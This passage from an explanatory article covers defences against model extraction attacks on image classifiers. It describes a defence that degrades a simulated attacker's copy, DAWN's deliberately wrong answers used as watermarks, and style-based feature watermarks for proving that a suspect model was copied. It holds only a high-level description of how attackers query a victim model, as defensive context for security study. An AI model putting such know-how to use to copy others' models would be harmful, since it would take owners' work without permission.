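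Cheng and colleagues try to avoid having to tell attackers from honest customers. Their defence replaces the victim with a group of models trained to match its answers on its own data while keeping a simulated attacker's copy inaccurate. The simulated attacker queries them with cropped, rotated and recoloured training images, so the defence doesn't depend on attackers sending unrelated images. It still has to give answers that are useful to honest customers but poor for training a copy, even when a customer and an attacker send the same image.

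### Proving ownership afterwards

If an attacker succeeds, the owner may still be able to show where the copy came from. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes watermarks, which the owner adds, from fingerprints, which rely on traits the model already has.

DAWN, a watermarking method that Atli and colleagues describe, occasionally returns a wrong answer and records it with the image. A substitute trained on these answers learns some of the same mistakes. The owner can later send the recorded images to a suspect model and count how many of the wrong answers it repeats. An independently trained model would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. The method works on Knockoff copies, but the owner must be able to query the suspect model. It also gives some honest customers wrong answers, which may be unacceptable in uses such as malware detection.

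Another approach embeds external features in the victim model before anyone queries it. The owner redraws a few training images in a distinctive style but keeps their labels, then trains a separate classifier to recognise whether a suspect model has learned from that style. Honest customers get no deliberately wrong answers, but the copy can pick up the mark only through the victim's answers to the images the attacker chose. Ordinary watermarks can be lost during copying because the attacker may never send the images that would reveal them. *T2S* (2026) presents a watermark designed to survive this kind of copying.
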